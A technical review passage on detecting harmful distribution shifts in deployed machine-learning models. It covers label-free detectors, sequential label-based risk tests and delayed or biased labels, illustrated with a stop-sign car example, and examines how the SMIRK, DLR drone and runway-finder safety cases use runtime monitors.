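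Pouget and colleagues limit the method to covariate shift and average accuracy, and say it does not address safety-critical uses where performance on individual or worst cases matters.

### Predicting where the model will fail

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, also train a second model, but theirs predicts the size of the first model's error from the input. The prediction can be rough because they use it only to separate inputs with large errors from the rest. They choose the threshold on labelled data so that less than 20% of the flagged inputs actually have small errors. In operation, they track the share of flagged inputs with a statistical bound that remains valid however long the monitor runs.

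Suppose that in validation the second model flags 10% of inputs, made up of 8% that have large errors and 2% that are false positives. It misses another 3% that have large errors, so 11% of inputs have large errors in total. In operation, the flagged share rises to 16%. If false positives are still at most 2% of inputs, at least 14% of inputs now have large errors. This exceeds the 11% in validation, so with enough data the monitor raises an alarm. A more sensitive version compares the 14% with the 8% that the second model caught in validation.

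The assumption that false positives do not become more common replaces stationarity. Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption on their own labeled data sets, and it held in only about half of the cases. When it failed, the increase in false positives was often below 1 percentage point.

Even when the assumption holds, it only limits false alarms. If the flagged share stays at 10%, the calculation shows that at least 8% of inputs have large errors, but it gives no upper limit, because the second model may be failing to flag a new kind of mistake. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that errors have stayed low when the monitor raises no alarm.

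The absence of an alarm can still be evidence that no harmful change has occurred if experiments show that the monitor usually catches such changes. On artificial changes to four tables of data, including house prices and bicycle rentals, the more sensitive version caught 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also trained a model to predict income from US census data in each state in 2014 and applied it to other states and later years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. At that detection rate, the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.9, which would raise a manufacturer's confidence that no harmful change has occurred from 90% to at most about 94.5%.

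### Models that try to disagree

Separately trained models tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) uses this pattern by training a few new models to stay accurate on familiar data while disagreeing with the deployed model as often as possible on the new batch. If they can disagree with it much more often than on a familiar batch, the training data do not determine the answers for the new batch, and the detector raises an alarm. D3M, a 2025 method from an overlapping group, uses the same idea in a three-stage test. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it has explicit guarantees for both false alarms and detection.

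These methods assume that the deployed model is likely to be wrong where the training data don't determine the answer. Amoukou and colleagues give a counterexample in which a perfect model separates two classes and the inputs then move into a region without training data. The model still classifies every input correctly, but another model could fit the training data just as well and give different answers in that region, so the detector raises a false alarm.

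They also tested Detectron on health survey data. It caught 98% of harmful changes when it had at least 3,000 new inputs, but about 60% of its alarms were false. It also raised an alarm on 1,126 of 1,700 samples of 100 inputs in which nothing had changed. Their own monitor caught 74% of harmful changes on the largest samples, with 4% false alarms. This comparison covers only one data set, and the developers of a rival method ran it.

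Nguyen and colleagues designed CALD, the monitor from the experiment with exchanged labels, for models such as TabPFN. It needs a small labelled set of familiar inputs, which they call the anchor:

1. The monitor records the model's own answers on the new, unlabelled batch.
2. It retrains the last part of the model for 50 short steps with two goals, to answer the anchor correctly and to move away from its recorded answers on the new batch.
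3. It measures the remaining error on the anchor and then restores the original model.
4. It does the same in advance for 50 familiar batches, which shows what anchor error is normal.
5. If the anchor error for the new batch is lower than for about 95% of the familiar ones, it raises an alarm.

A low anchor error triggers the alarm because the model reaches a lower anchor error when the batch is unfamiliar. A familiar batch resembles the anchor, so unlearning the answers on the batch also damages the answers on the anchor. On an unfamiliar batch, the model can change its answers without affecting those on the anchor.

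If the developers fix a monitor's settings in advance, its false-alarm rate is at most 5% plus $1/51$, or about 7%. This guarantee doesn't cover the main experiments, in which Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate partly by using data they knew had changed. A fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average.

They also prove a lower bound on the gap between the two anchor errors:

$$E[\lambda_{\text{familiar}}] - E[\lambda_{\text{changed}}] \;\ge\; T\eta\,(\gamma - \varepsilon B) - O(T^2\eta^2)$$

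Here $\lambda$ is the anchor error after retraining, $T$ the number of steps and $\eta$ the step size. $\gamma$ measures how strongly the two goals interfere on familiar data, $\varepsilon$ measures how much the changed inputs still overlap with the anchor inside the model, and $B$ combines other constants. The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\gamma/B$. The proof guarantees this for distant shifts, where the changed inputs hardly overlap with the old ones.

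Nguyen and colleagues estimated these constants on ten benchmarks, and the condition held on none of them. They say the theorem certifies detection only for distant shifts. They measured the interference directly instead, and in nine of the ten cases it was weaker on changed data, as the explanation predicts. The gap between theorem and practice matters a great deal for the car, because with more rain at night, the old and new images overlap completely.

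Nguyen and colleagues ran experiments on 14 data sets and counted a change as harmful if the model lost more than 4.8 points of accuracy. The table shows how often CALD and a kernel test on the inputs each raised an alarm on seven of those data sets, using one of the two models they tested.

| Data set | Accuracy lost (points) | CALD alarms | Kernel test alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | −9.4 (a gain) | 0% | 100% |
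| Diabetes Readmission | −2.3 (a gain) | 100% | 100% |
| Bank Marketing | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA (portraits) | 4.5 | 3% | 46% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 7.4 | 99% | 91% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 8.9 | 100% | 100% |
| UCI Heart (heart patients) | 15.6 | 71% | 100% |

CALD never raised an alarm on the Adult Income data, where accuracy rose by more than 9 points, while twelve of the fifteen rival methods raised one every time. But it always raised an alarm on the diabetes records, where accuracy also rose, and it missed 29% of the batches of heart patients, where accuracy fell by more than 15 points. Its performance also depends heavily on the underlying model, and with the other model it caught only 19% of the changed tissue images.

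Nguyen and colleagues use the identity for accuracy lost to explain the false alarms. Only changes on inputs that the model gets wrong affect accuracy, but the anchor error responds to changes on any input. They conclude that no monitor that uses only the model's features can raise alarms exactly when a change is harmful.

### Whether the new assumption is easier to defend

Most of these assumptions are weaker than stationarity. If nothing has changed, the confidence threshold still matches the error rate, the second model is as well calibrated as before, and false positives are no more common. All three can also stay true in a wet winter, when stationarity fails. They are therefore at least as likely to hold as stationarity, which is an advantage for an argument that has to last for years.

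These assumptions are harder to check than stationarity, however. The manufacturer can compare road images with validation images and find at least some violations of stationarity. Checking that confidence still matches accuracy requires labels from the changed conditions, and the monitor was meant to make those labels unnecessary. Amoukou and colleagues could report that their assumption failed in half of the cases only because they had the labels. These monitors, too, cannot detect a pure concept shift.

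The size of the tolerated loss also matters. A mapping service that can accept a loss of 3 points in accuracy could reasonably cite a "suitable" verdict, supported by an occasional labelled sample. The stop-sign component has a limit of 0.2%, and Nguyen and colleagues count losses up to 24 times that size as benign.

The manufacturer's best case for a swap is a change in the proportions of known scenes. The manufacturer then has to defend the assumption, as in the framework of Herd and colleagues, that the miss rate within each kind of scene stays the same. It can partly test this before the change happens by photographing stop signs in night rain in several cities and years and checking whether the miss rates agree. It cannot do this for a sign that the authorities have not yet designed, so in that case the confidence methods would have to rely on an untested assumption.

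## Collecting ground truth during operation

To avoid untested assumptions about the miss rate, the manufacturer can have staff check saved images from some of the junctions its cars pass. For each image, they decide whether it shows a stop sign that applies to the car, then compare their answer with the model's.

Labels can distinguish changes that produce similar readings on an input monitor. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, used American survey data on income and found that inputs from Washington DC and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate, however, is 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. About 90 labels from South Dakota would usually reveal the increase. Labels can also reveal a pure concept shift, because staff don't calculate them from the image with an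 old model.

### How many labels

If staff check about 1,500 stop signs and the model has missed none, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.002. A model with a miss rate of exactly 0.002 would detect all 1,500 signs only 5% of the time. To reach the 99.99% confidence of the original test, staff would need to check about 4,600 signs and find no misses.

A good component will usually fail this test. With a true miss rate of 0.0015, it has only about an 11% chance of detecting all 1,500 signs. For an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that such a component is below the limit, the manufacturer needs about 45,000 labelled stop signs from independent encounters and can allow up to 74 misses. Staff also have to check junctions where the model reported nothing, since any missed signs will be there. If one junction in ten has a stop sign, they have to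 review 450,000 images to find 45,000 signs.

A sample that takes long to collect also describes old conditions. At 100 stop signs a day, collecting 45,000 takes 450 days. Suppose the miss rate is 0.001 for the first 360 days and 0.005 for the last 90. The average is 0.0018, so a claim that the average is below 0.002 would be true even though the current rate is two and a half times that limit.

### A test that runs after every label

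Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that the manufacturer can check as often as it likes:

1. Before deployment, it measures the model's error rate on labelled reference data and calculates an upper bound $\hat U$ on the true rate.
2. It chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the rise in the error rate that it is willing to ignore.
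3. In operation, after each new label, it calculates a lower bound $\hat L_t$ on the average error rate since monitoring began.
4. It raises an alarm if $\hat L_t > \hat U + \varepsilon$.

Each bound has a small probability of being wrong, for example 2.5%. If the average error rate never exceeds the reference rate by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong, so in this example the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including conditions that keep changing, as long as the labelled cases are independent. The manufacturer can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as 0.002.

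The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, and an ordinary confidence bound does not. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data with a known average and recalculated an ordinary 90% bound after each of up to 1,000 observations. The share of runs in which this bound had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%, while the share for their own bound stayed within 10%.

They also trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Only shifting the digits sideways, arguably the distortion people notice least, consistently did harm. Blurred digits and digits with a zigzag drawn over them did not consistently raise an alarm, although an input monitor would probably have flagged them.

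Theory gives the least number of labels that such a test needs on average. If the miss rate rises to $r$, the limit is $\tau$ and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, that number is

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{h(r)}, \qquad h(r) = r\ln\frac{r}{\tau} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\tau}$$

Cao uses the same quantity $h(r)$. In the earlier example, a law makes signs with a certain small plate binding, which raises the miss rate to 0.0115 without changing the images. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the test needs at least about 280 labelled stop signs to detect the increase. If night rain raises the rate to 0.0059, the test needs at least about 1,200.

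The average since monitoring began changes slowly after a long quiet period. If the manufacturer has already labelled 10,000 signs at a miss rate of 0.0015, the average passes 0.002 only after about 530 more signs at the new rate of 0.0115. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does, but it guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to the same problem, and its expected delay is also shorter for larger rises in error.

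As with the monitor of Amoukou and colleagues, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so an absence of alarms cannot support a safety claim by itself. To show that the operational miss rate is acceptable, the manufacturer needs an upper bound on it below 0.002, which the 45,000 signs provide. A smaller sample can still be strong evidence against a large change in the miss rate. If staff check 500 stop signs and find no misses, that result is about 150 times as probable at a miss rate of 0.0015 as at 0.0115.

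### Adding a model's guesses to a few labels

A second model could predict the correct answers for images that nobody has labelled. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled images to correct for the second model's mistakes. Suppose the deployed model's error rate, measured against the second model's answers, is 6% on 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 labelled images, the same method gives 5%, but the true error rate is 9%. The second model's answers therefore understate the error rate by 4 percentage points, and adding these to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 10%.

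The estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is, because the labelled images correct for its bias. A bad second model only makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues limit this effect by using past data to set the weight on its guesses. They then use the estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which still limits false alarms without any assumption about the second model. The methods from the previous section, which use no labels, need such an assumption.

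In one experiment, each time step brought 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images, which gradually became noisier. The error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The test with guesses raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test with labels alone did so at about step 800. A method without labels never raised an alarm. In another experiment, a small language model answered questions and crossed the limit at step 280. The test with labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the test with guesses did so between steps 450 and 509, depending on how capable the second model was. The guesses brought the alarm forward by a useful but modest amount. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is far too high for most safety arguments.

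For the car, the saving depends on whether the second model reports missed signs where there are none. At a miss rate of 0.002 and one stop sign per ten junctions, the car misses a sign at 2 junctions in 10,000. The table is for a second model that finds 80% of these misses, with 15 unlabelled images for each labelled one and the best possible weight on the model's guesses.

| Junctions where the second model invents a missed sign | Labels needed for the same precision |
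|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |

Real misses are so rare that even a few invented ones outnumber them.

### Telling a new rule from new inputs

An alarm from these tests doesn't show what has changed, which the manufacturer needs to know. If only the mix of scenes has changed, the validation images are still correctly labelled and the manufacturer can reweight them to match the new mix. If the rule linking images to labels has changed, some of the old labels are now wrong.

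*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two monitors side by side. Both are conformal test martingales, the betting-based tests described earlier for whether the data have changed. One tracks only the inputs, while the other tracks the model's errors and therefore needs labels. When the input monitor detects a change, the error monitor starts to give more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs. If this reweighting accounts for the new errors, the error monitor raises no alarm.

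| Input monitor | Error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| change | no alarm | mild covariate shift |
| change | alarm | covariate shift too large to correct for |
| no change | alarm | concept shift |

On a table of medical expenses, a covariate shift made the model's prediction intervals contain the correct answer more often than before. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. Prinster and colleagues also compared their monitor, WATCH, with the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas on concept shifts in three tables. With the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH needed on average 116, 190 and 173 labelled cases to detect the shifts, against 537, 603 and 803 for the older test. With a limit on the average time between false alarms instead, the difference was much smaller (102, 156 and 143 against 111, 154 and 193). The comparison somewhat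 favours WATCH, because it responds to any unexplained change in the errors, while the older test responds only to evidence that the error rate has risen.

To diagnose a concept shift, WATCH relies on its input monitor raising no alarm. If that monitor is too weak to detect more rain at night, WATCH will report a concept shift when only the weather has changed. Prinster and colleagues have also corrected the theorem behind their limit on false alarms, adding a missing condition on how new cases depend on earlier ones. They say the condition holds in the setting they test, so their experiments are unaffected.

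Oda rebuilt the WATCH monitor for the comparison described earlier. His own alternative trains two classifiers to guess whether a case is recent or from the reference data. One sees only the input, and the other sees the input and the correct answer. If the rule linking inputs to answers is unchanged, the answer gives no extra information about which set a case came from, so the second classifier can do no better than the first. If the inputs have changed so much that the two sets hardly overlap, the monitor reports that they cannot be compared. A redesigned sign could correctly lead to this result.

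In 40 runs on artificial streams, 30 of them with a change, Oda's monitor raised no false alarms and always identified the type of change correctly. He notes that the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. He also measured how useful it is to know the type of change. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. After one of the rule changes, accuracy was 86.2% for a retrained model and 60.4% for one that was never retrained.

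### Labels that arrive late

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time until the correct answer arrives the blind period. In consumer lending, it can last years. He simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. As with his loan data, his input monitors never detected a change that affected only the rule linking inputs to correct answers.

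Card payments come closest to a deployed example. According to Solozobov, banks learn that a payment was fraudulent when the customer reports it, and payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. He describes PRODEM, a system by Lebichot and others that uses Mastercard data to predict from available signals whether a fraud model is getting worse. It makes one estimate per month, which he considers too infrequent for decisions that companies make daily or weekly. The data are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot check the results.

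Delayed labels need not bias the test. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) shows that an error bound stays valid if the system chooses cases to label uniformly at random and without regard to labels it hasn't seen yet, though the bound is wider while labels are outstanding. In Oda's experiments, delaying the labels by 1,000 or 2,000 cases delayed the detection of rule changes from 1,300 cases to 2,300 or 3,300.

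When labels arrive late, the manufacturer must look back further by the length of the delay, as Prati and de Faria (2026) show in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 junctions a day, road workers hold up a stop paddle at one in 1,000 of them, and staff label a random 10% of junctions. Three days of data then give a 95% chance of at least one labelled paddle. If labels take 14 days to arrive, the manufacturer has to look back 17 days.

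Labeling delays bias the estimate if their length depends on the label. If drivers complain about missed signs within a day but routine checks take a month, the newest labels contain too many misses.

### Labels that mislead

Sometimes labels exist only where the system acted. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A car that saves images only when it reports a stop sign never saves an image of a sign it missed, so its measured miss rate would be zero. Prati and de Faria recommend auditing a random share of the cases where the system did not act. If staff check 5% of the junctions where the model reported nothing, each miss they find counts as 20 in the estimate. Calibrated probabilities from the model can fill some of the gaps, but without an audit nobody can check them on the cases the system rejects.

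The system can also change the outcome it is checked against. Suppose a hospital model warns of 80 out of 100 patients who would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment prevents it in 30 of them. The records then show 70 cases of sepsis, of which the model predicted 50. Its measured sensitivity is 71% instead of 80%, and 30 correct warnings look like false alarms. Similarly, if the car's manufacturer assumes there was no stop sign whenever the car didn't stop, every miss counts as a correct answer. Labeling what the image shows is safer than inferring the answer from what happened next. Running a model in parallel without letting it influence any decision also avoids the problem, and Solozobov reports that large payment processors routinely test new models this way.

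Annotators may also repeat the model's mistakes. If they see the model's answer first and accept it in 30% of the cases where it missed a sign, a true rate of 0.0025 would be measured as 0.00175, which is below the limit. After the law on small plates changes, annotators with old instructions would make the same mistake as the model, and collecting more labels would not reveal the change. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't help, because it corrects the second model only towards the annotators' answers. The manufacturer can hide the model's answers from annotators, mix in images whose correct answers it already knows, and have someone check the instructions against current traffic law.

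### Labels and detectors together

We can now calculate how long a harmful change could last and how many misses it would cause. Suppose the miss rate before the change is 0.0015, the fleet encounters 1,000 stop signs a day, and staff label a random 100 of them. The labels take 14 days to arrive, and the manufacturer switches the function off as soon as the test raises an alarm. The table uses the minimum number of labels from the formula above, so a real test would take longer.

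| Miss rate after the change | Labels needed | Days until the alarm | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0030 | 13,800 | 152 | 228 |
| 0.0040 | 3,900 | 53 | 132 |
| 0.0059 | 1,200 | 26 | 114 |
| 0.0115 | 280 | 17 | 168 |

Here the smaller rise causes more extra misses than the larger one because it lasts much longer. With one such change in a year, the rise to 0.0115 brings the year's average miss rate to 0.00196, just under the limit, while the rise to 0.0030 brings it to 0.0021, which is over. For the argument, the manufacturer also has to estimate how often harmful changes occur, using the kind of estimate that Kläs and colleagues make for $p_{\text{out}}$.

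The timing of the labels matters as well. If staff label one large sample every 90 days, a change to 0.0115 just after a sample could go undetected for 104 days, including the 14-day delay, and cause 1,040 extra misses. A detector is most useful between samples. Cao proves that if a monitor labels a share $b$ of inputs in normal operation and chooses what to label using only earlier labels, its worst-case delay includes a wait of about $1/b$ inputs, or about 100 inputs at 1%. A monitor that also tracks the inputs can avoid this wait by labelling everything as soon as the inputs look different. In Cao's scheme, only the labels can raise the alarm, so an input shift alone never does.

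Cao shows that no monitoring of the inputs can avoid the wait when only the correct answers change. The manufacturer should therefore calculate the exposure as if the detector never raised an alarm. It can make an exception for changes with a measured detection rate, such as border crossings detected by the GPS check.

When a detector selects which images to label, a harmless shift can greatly increase the labeling work. The detector's threshold reflects the old conditions, so it can flag nearly every image, as it did in Cao's experiments. Once the labels show that the model still works, the manufacturer can add the new images to the reference data and reset the threshold.

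A detector can also help choose which images to label on an ordinary day. Suppose it flags 100 of every 10,000 junctions where the model reported nothing, and those 100 include 80% of the misses. Staff label all 100 and a random 5% of the rest, counting each miss in the random part as 20. These 595 labels estimate the number of misses as precisely as about 2,100 labels chosen at random. If the detector flags none of a new kind of miss, the estimate for that kind is still unbiased, but only as precise as one from about 500 random labels.

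## How published safety arguments use detectors

The stop-sign car is an invented example, but a few teams have published how they used a detector in a system they built. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports flight tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) of a drone that looks for people on a landing pad. The aircraft-landing study by Dario and colleagues measures how much three monitors help a model that finds runways. Only SMIRK has a full safety case, but the other two studies report measurements that a safety case could cite.

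| System | What the detector checks | What an alarm does |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | the part of the image around a reported pedestrian | stops the car from braking automatically |
| DLR drone | altitude, speed, camera angle, position and four image properties | marks the model's output as untrustworthy and warns the pilot |
| Runway finder | the aircraft's position and attitude, four image properties and the model's inner values | discards the model's answer |

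### Protection in the SMIRK safety case

SMIRK has a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, checks whether the detected pedestrian resembles those in the training data. If the autoencoder rebuilds the image badly, the car doesn't brake. Otherwise, the car brakes at full power if the detection also passes a few simple rules, such as that a pedestrian can't be in midair.

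An alarm prevents braking here, although alarms usually make a system more cautious. Borg and colleagues chose this response because they worry about "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. A driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking but can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses. However, an alarm on a real pedestrian turns a correct detection into a miss.

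The safety case allows false positives on at most 0.1% of images within 80 m. On the verification images, which an independent team used for testing, the network alone had a rate of 0.21% and failed. Adding an autoencoder as the detector reduced the rate to 0.015%. Besides pedestrians, the tests included only simple shapes, with spheres and cones in an internal test and cubes and pyramids in the verification images. The detector rejected every shape that the network had mistaken for a pedestrian. This is a sound way to give a detector credit in a safety argument because the developers measured how the network and detector performed together.

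In the same tests, at distances within 80 m, the detector removed 307 false positives from the verification images but also rejected 2,762 images in which the network had correctly found a pedestrian. Nearly all of these 2,762 images showed the same pedestrian figure.

| Pedestrian in the verification images | Images with a correct detection | Rejected by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Male road worker | 67,555 | 2,546 |
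| Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 13 |
| Child | 63,408 | 203 |

The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Road workers are in the stated operational design domain, but nobody in the training data looked like one. The detector correctly flagged the road worker as unfamiliar, but the system should still brake for him.

All 2,762 rejections happened within 50 m, where the safety case allows a miss rate of 7%. The detector raised the overall miss rate there from 0.18% to 3.2%, so the component passes. Borg and colleagues also checked the child separately, as the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.81%. They give no separate miss rate for the road worker. Each type of pedestrian went through the same 616 simulated scenarios, so the road worker probably appears in about as many images within 50 m as the child, who appears in 30,731. The detector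 alone would then reject about 8% of the road worker's images, which is over the 7% limit. At roadworks, where most pedestrians are road workers, the component would probably not meet its requirement.

A second requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images. The detector raised the share of sequences with more than one miss from 0.13% to 2.3%. The safety case still records a pass because its table of results uses a limit of 3%.

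SMIRK also permanently treats an object as an anomaly after rejecting it once, so one bad image can prevent braking for the rest of the approach. The share of approaches with at least one rejection therefore matters more than the share of images rejected, but the safety case doesn't include it. In the system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian, although two ended in a collision. Only four of the 25 involved the road worker.

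### Evidence in the SMIRK safety case

The detector also serves as evidence in the safety case. The final part contains the claim that the component's two requirements, to identify pedestrians and to reject objects unlike the training data, "continue to be satisfied during the operation of SMIRK". The claim rests partly on the design monitoring erroneous inputs and outputs sufficiently and responding to them acceptably. For both points the safety case cites the autoencoder and the rules around it. The safety case doesn't separate this use of the detector from its use as protection.

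The detector, an autoencoder, cannot support the claim that SMIRK still identifies pedestrians. It runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it raises no alarm when the network misses one. If fog made the network miss half of all pedestrians, the detector would process fewer images and might raise fewer alarms.

An earlier design might have provided better evidence that the validation conditions still held. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But it couldn't separate simple shapes from pedestrians, because the object filled only a small part of the image and the background dominated the reconstruction error. So they switched to the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. This made the detector useful against ghost braking, but it lost most of its ability to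 detect changes in light or weather. The stated domain requires clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, and the safety case includes no other monitor for these conditions.

The detector has two further gaps. SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 m away, because at close range it couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a lack of close-up training images. The detection rate is also unknown for anything other than the test shapes. The paper's definition of ghost braking gives an animal and a traffic cone as examples of objects that could trigger it, and the autoencoder may separate a deer from pedestrians less reliably than it does a pyramid. The test images of shapes came from only 80 simulated crossings. In the system tests, 26 scenarios with shapes produced no ghost braking. Even if these were independent random encounters, the 95%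 upper confidence bound on the ghost braking rate would still be about 11%.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list the limited variety of non-pedestrian objects among their main lessons and warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### The DLR landing monitor

Torens and colleagues consider an air taxi that must not land while anyone is on the pad. Their flight tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. A neural network searched the images from a downward-facing camera for people. One monitor checked that the drone was flying at an altitude of 20 to 50 m, at no more than 10 m/s, with the camera tilted no more than 10 degrees, and inside marked areas of the airfield. A second monitor checked the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of each image, a design that Dario and colleagues later adapted. If either check fails,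 the software treats the network's output as untrustworthy and the pilot has to judge the image. The team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot.

The team flew twelve flights, six of them deliberately outside the limits, and labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand.

| Images | People found (recall) | Reports that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 51% | 74% |
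| Within the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle | 87% | 96% |

This supports a claim that the flight-condition monitor offers protection, since it removes images on which the network does badly. The size of the gain depends on how many flights the team chose to fly outside the limits. Most routine flights would stay inside them, so the monitor would have far fewer images to remove.

The table also shows that passing the check gives little assurance, because the network still misses one person in eight inside the limits. The drone can take many images of the same pad, but consecutive images are similar, so the network is likely to miss the same person again. The lower altitude limit leaves another gap, because the monitor rejects every image below 20 m and someone could still walk onto the pad while the air taxi descends.

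Torens and colleagues also use the monitor as evidence, describing the marked flight areas as one of many ways to assure that the network's inputs resemble its training data. The position check prevents some mismatches, because a drone over the airfield cannot photograph streets, trees or houses. It cannot detect snow on the concrete or a change in people's clothing. The operating conditions also include good weather, but none of the flight-condition checks measures it.

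The evidence for the image monitor comes from a single fault. For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed about the same, but the edge measure separated the two groups completely, with values of at most 0.01 with tape and at least 0.1 without it. The paper says that detecting blur this way "might be feasible", which is a fair reading of one flight, but its conclusion that runtime monitoring plays an important role in operational safety goes beyond that evidence. Dario and colleagues built a detector on the same four properties, and it flagged every image with medium defocus blur but only 34% of those with light defocus blur. The tape test is therefore little evidence that the monitor would detect weaker blur.

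The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets a more demanding objective in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which Torens and colleagues quote. An applicant should design the system to monitor that its inputs stay within the specified limits "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". The flight-condition checks cover only the range. Suppose the training images were spread evenly between 20 and 50 m and the drone later always flew at 48 m. Every image would pass, although people would look smaller than in most training images. An operator could also check the distribution by recording the altitudes over many flights and comparing them with those in the test data. For altitude this would be easy, because the drone already measures it.

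### Three monitors on a runway finder

Dario and colleagues place three monitors in series. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approved approach path, and another checks the four image properties. The third compares the model's last-layer values with those it produced on training images it got right. Dario and colleagues present all three as protection and measure them by their effect on the model's errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

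The table gives shares of all 2,212 uncorrupted test images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the others. An answer counts as wrong if the model misses the runway, reports one that isn't there or places its outline too inaccurately.

| Monitors | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
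| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model's inner values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors reject about half of the wrong answers, but they also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed 41% of the wrong answers. The model is wrong on 17.7% of the images that pass all three monitors, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. A right answer is only 1.17 times as likely as a wrong one to pass all three (the likelihood ratio). The third monitor, which uses the model's own values, is the most selective. Of the answers it rejects, 38% are wrong, compared with about 22% for each of the other two.

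These figures depend on a strict standard for the runway outline, so some of the wrong answers are probably small misplacements. A monitor might do better against large errors, which the study does not count separately. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

Corrupted images show the difference between using a monitor for protection and using it as evidence. In medium fog, the image monitor rejected 79% of images, although the model was wrong on only 26%. This is wasteful as protection, but the study describes it as acceptable because such conditions are rare in practice. The alarms are still correct as evidence, because the stated domain excludes fog and the validation result does not apply to it. The position monitor cannot detect fog, which doesn't change the aircraft's position.

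The stated operating conditions of all three systems include good weather, but none of the systems measures it directly. The simulator and the image generator keep the weather fixed, and the DLR team flew on days with good light. In operation, a visibility sensor or an airport weather report would check the weather more reliably than an image detector.

### Keeping the argument up to date

Hodge and colleagues want the safety case to include evidence that the system will stay safe for as long as it operates, not just a monitor with an alarm threshold. Developers should maintain the safety case after approval. During operation, the system should keep checking that it meets its requirements and log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. An update strategy should state the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the underlying problem. They also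 recommend looking for unusual samples and for trends within sets of samples.

SMIRK implements only the immediate response that this advice calls for. A rejection stops the car from braking, but the safety case describes no later review of rejected objects, and Borg and colleagues leave updating the safety case to future research. The DLR prototype comes closer to following the advice. It counts the images its monitor has rejected, in total and over the last 30 seconds, and shows the counts to the pilot. An engineer could also follow these counts from month to month to see a trend.

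The review also suggests using detectors as an acceptance criterion during development. The SMIRK results show how this could work. A high alarm rate on one kind of pedestrian inside the stated domain, such as road workers, means the training data have a gap. The developers could then refuse to release the component until they had added images of road workers and repeated the test.

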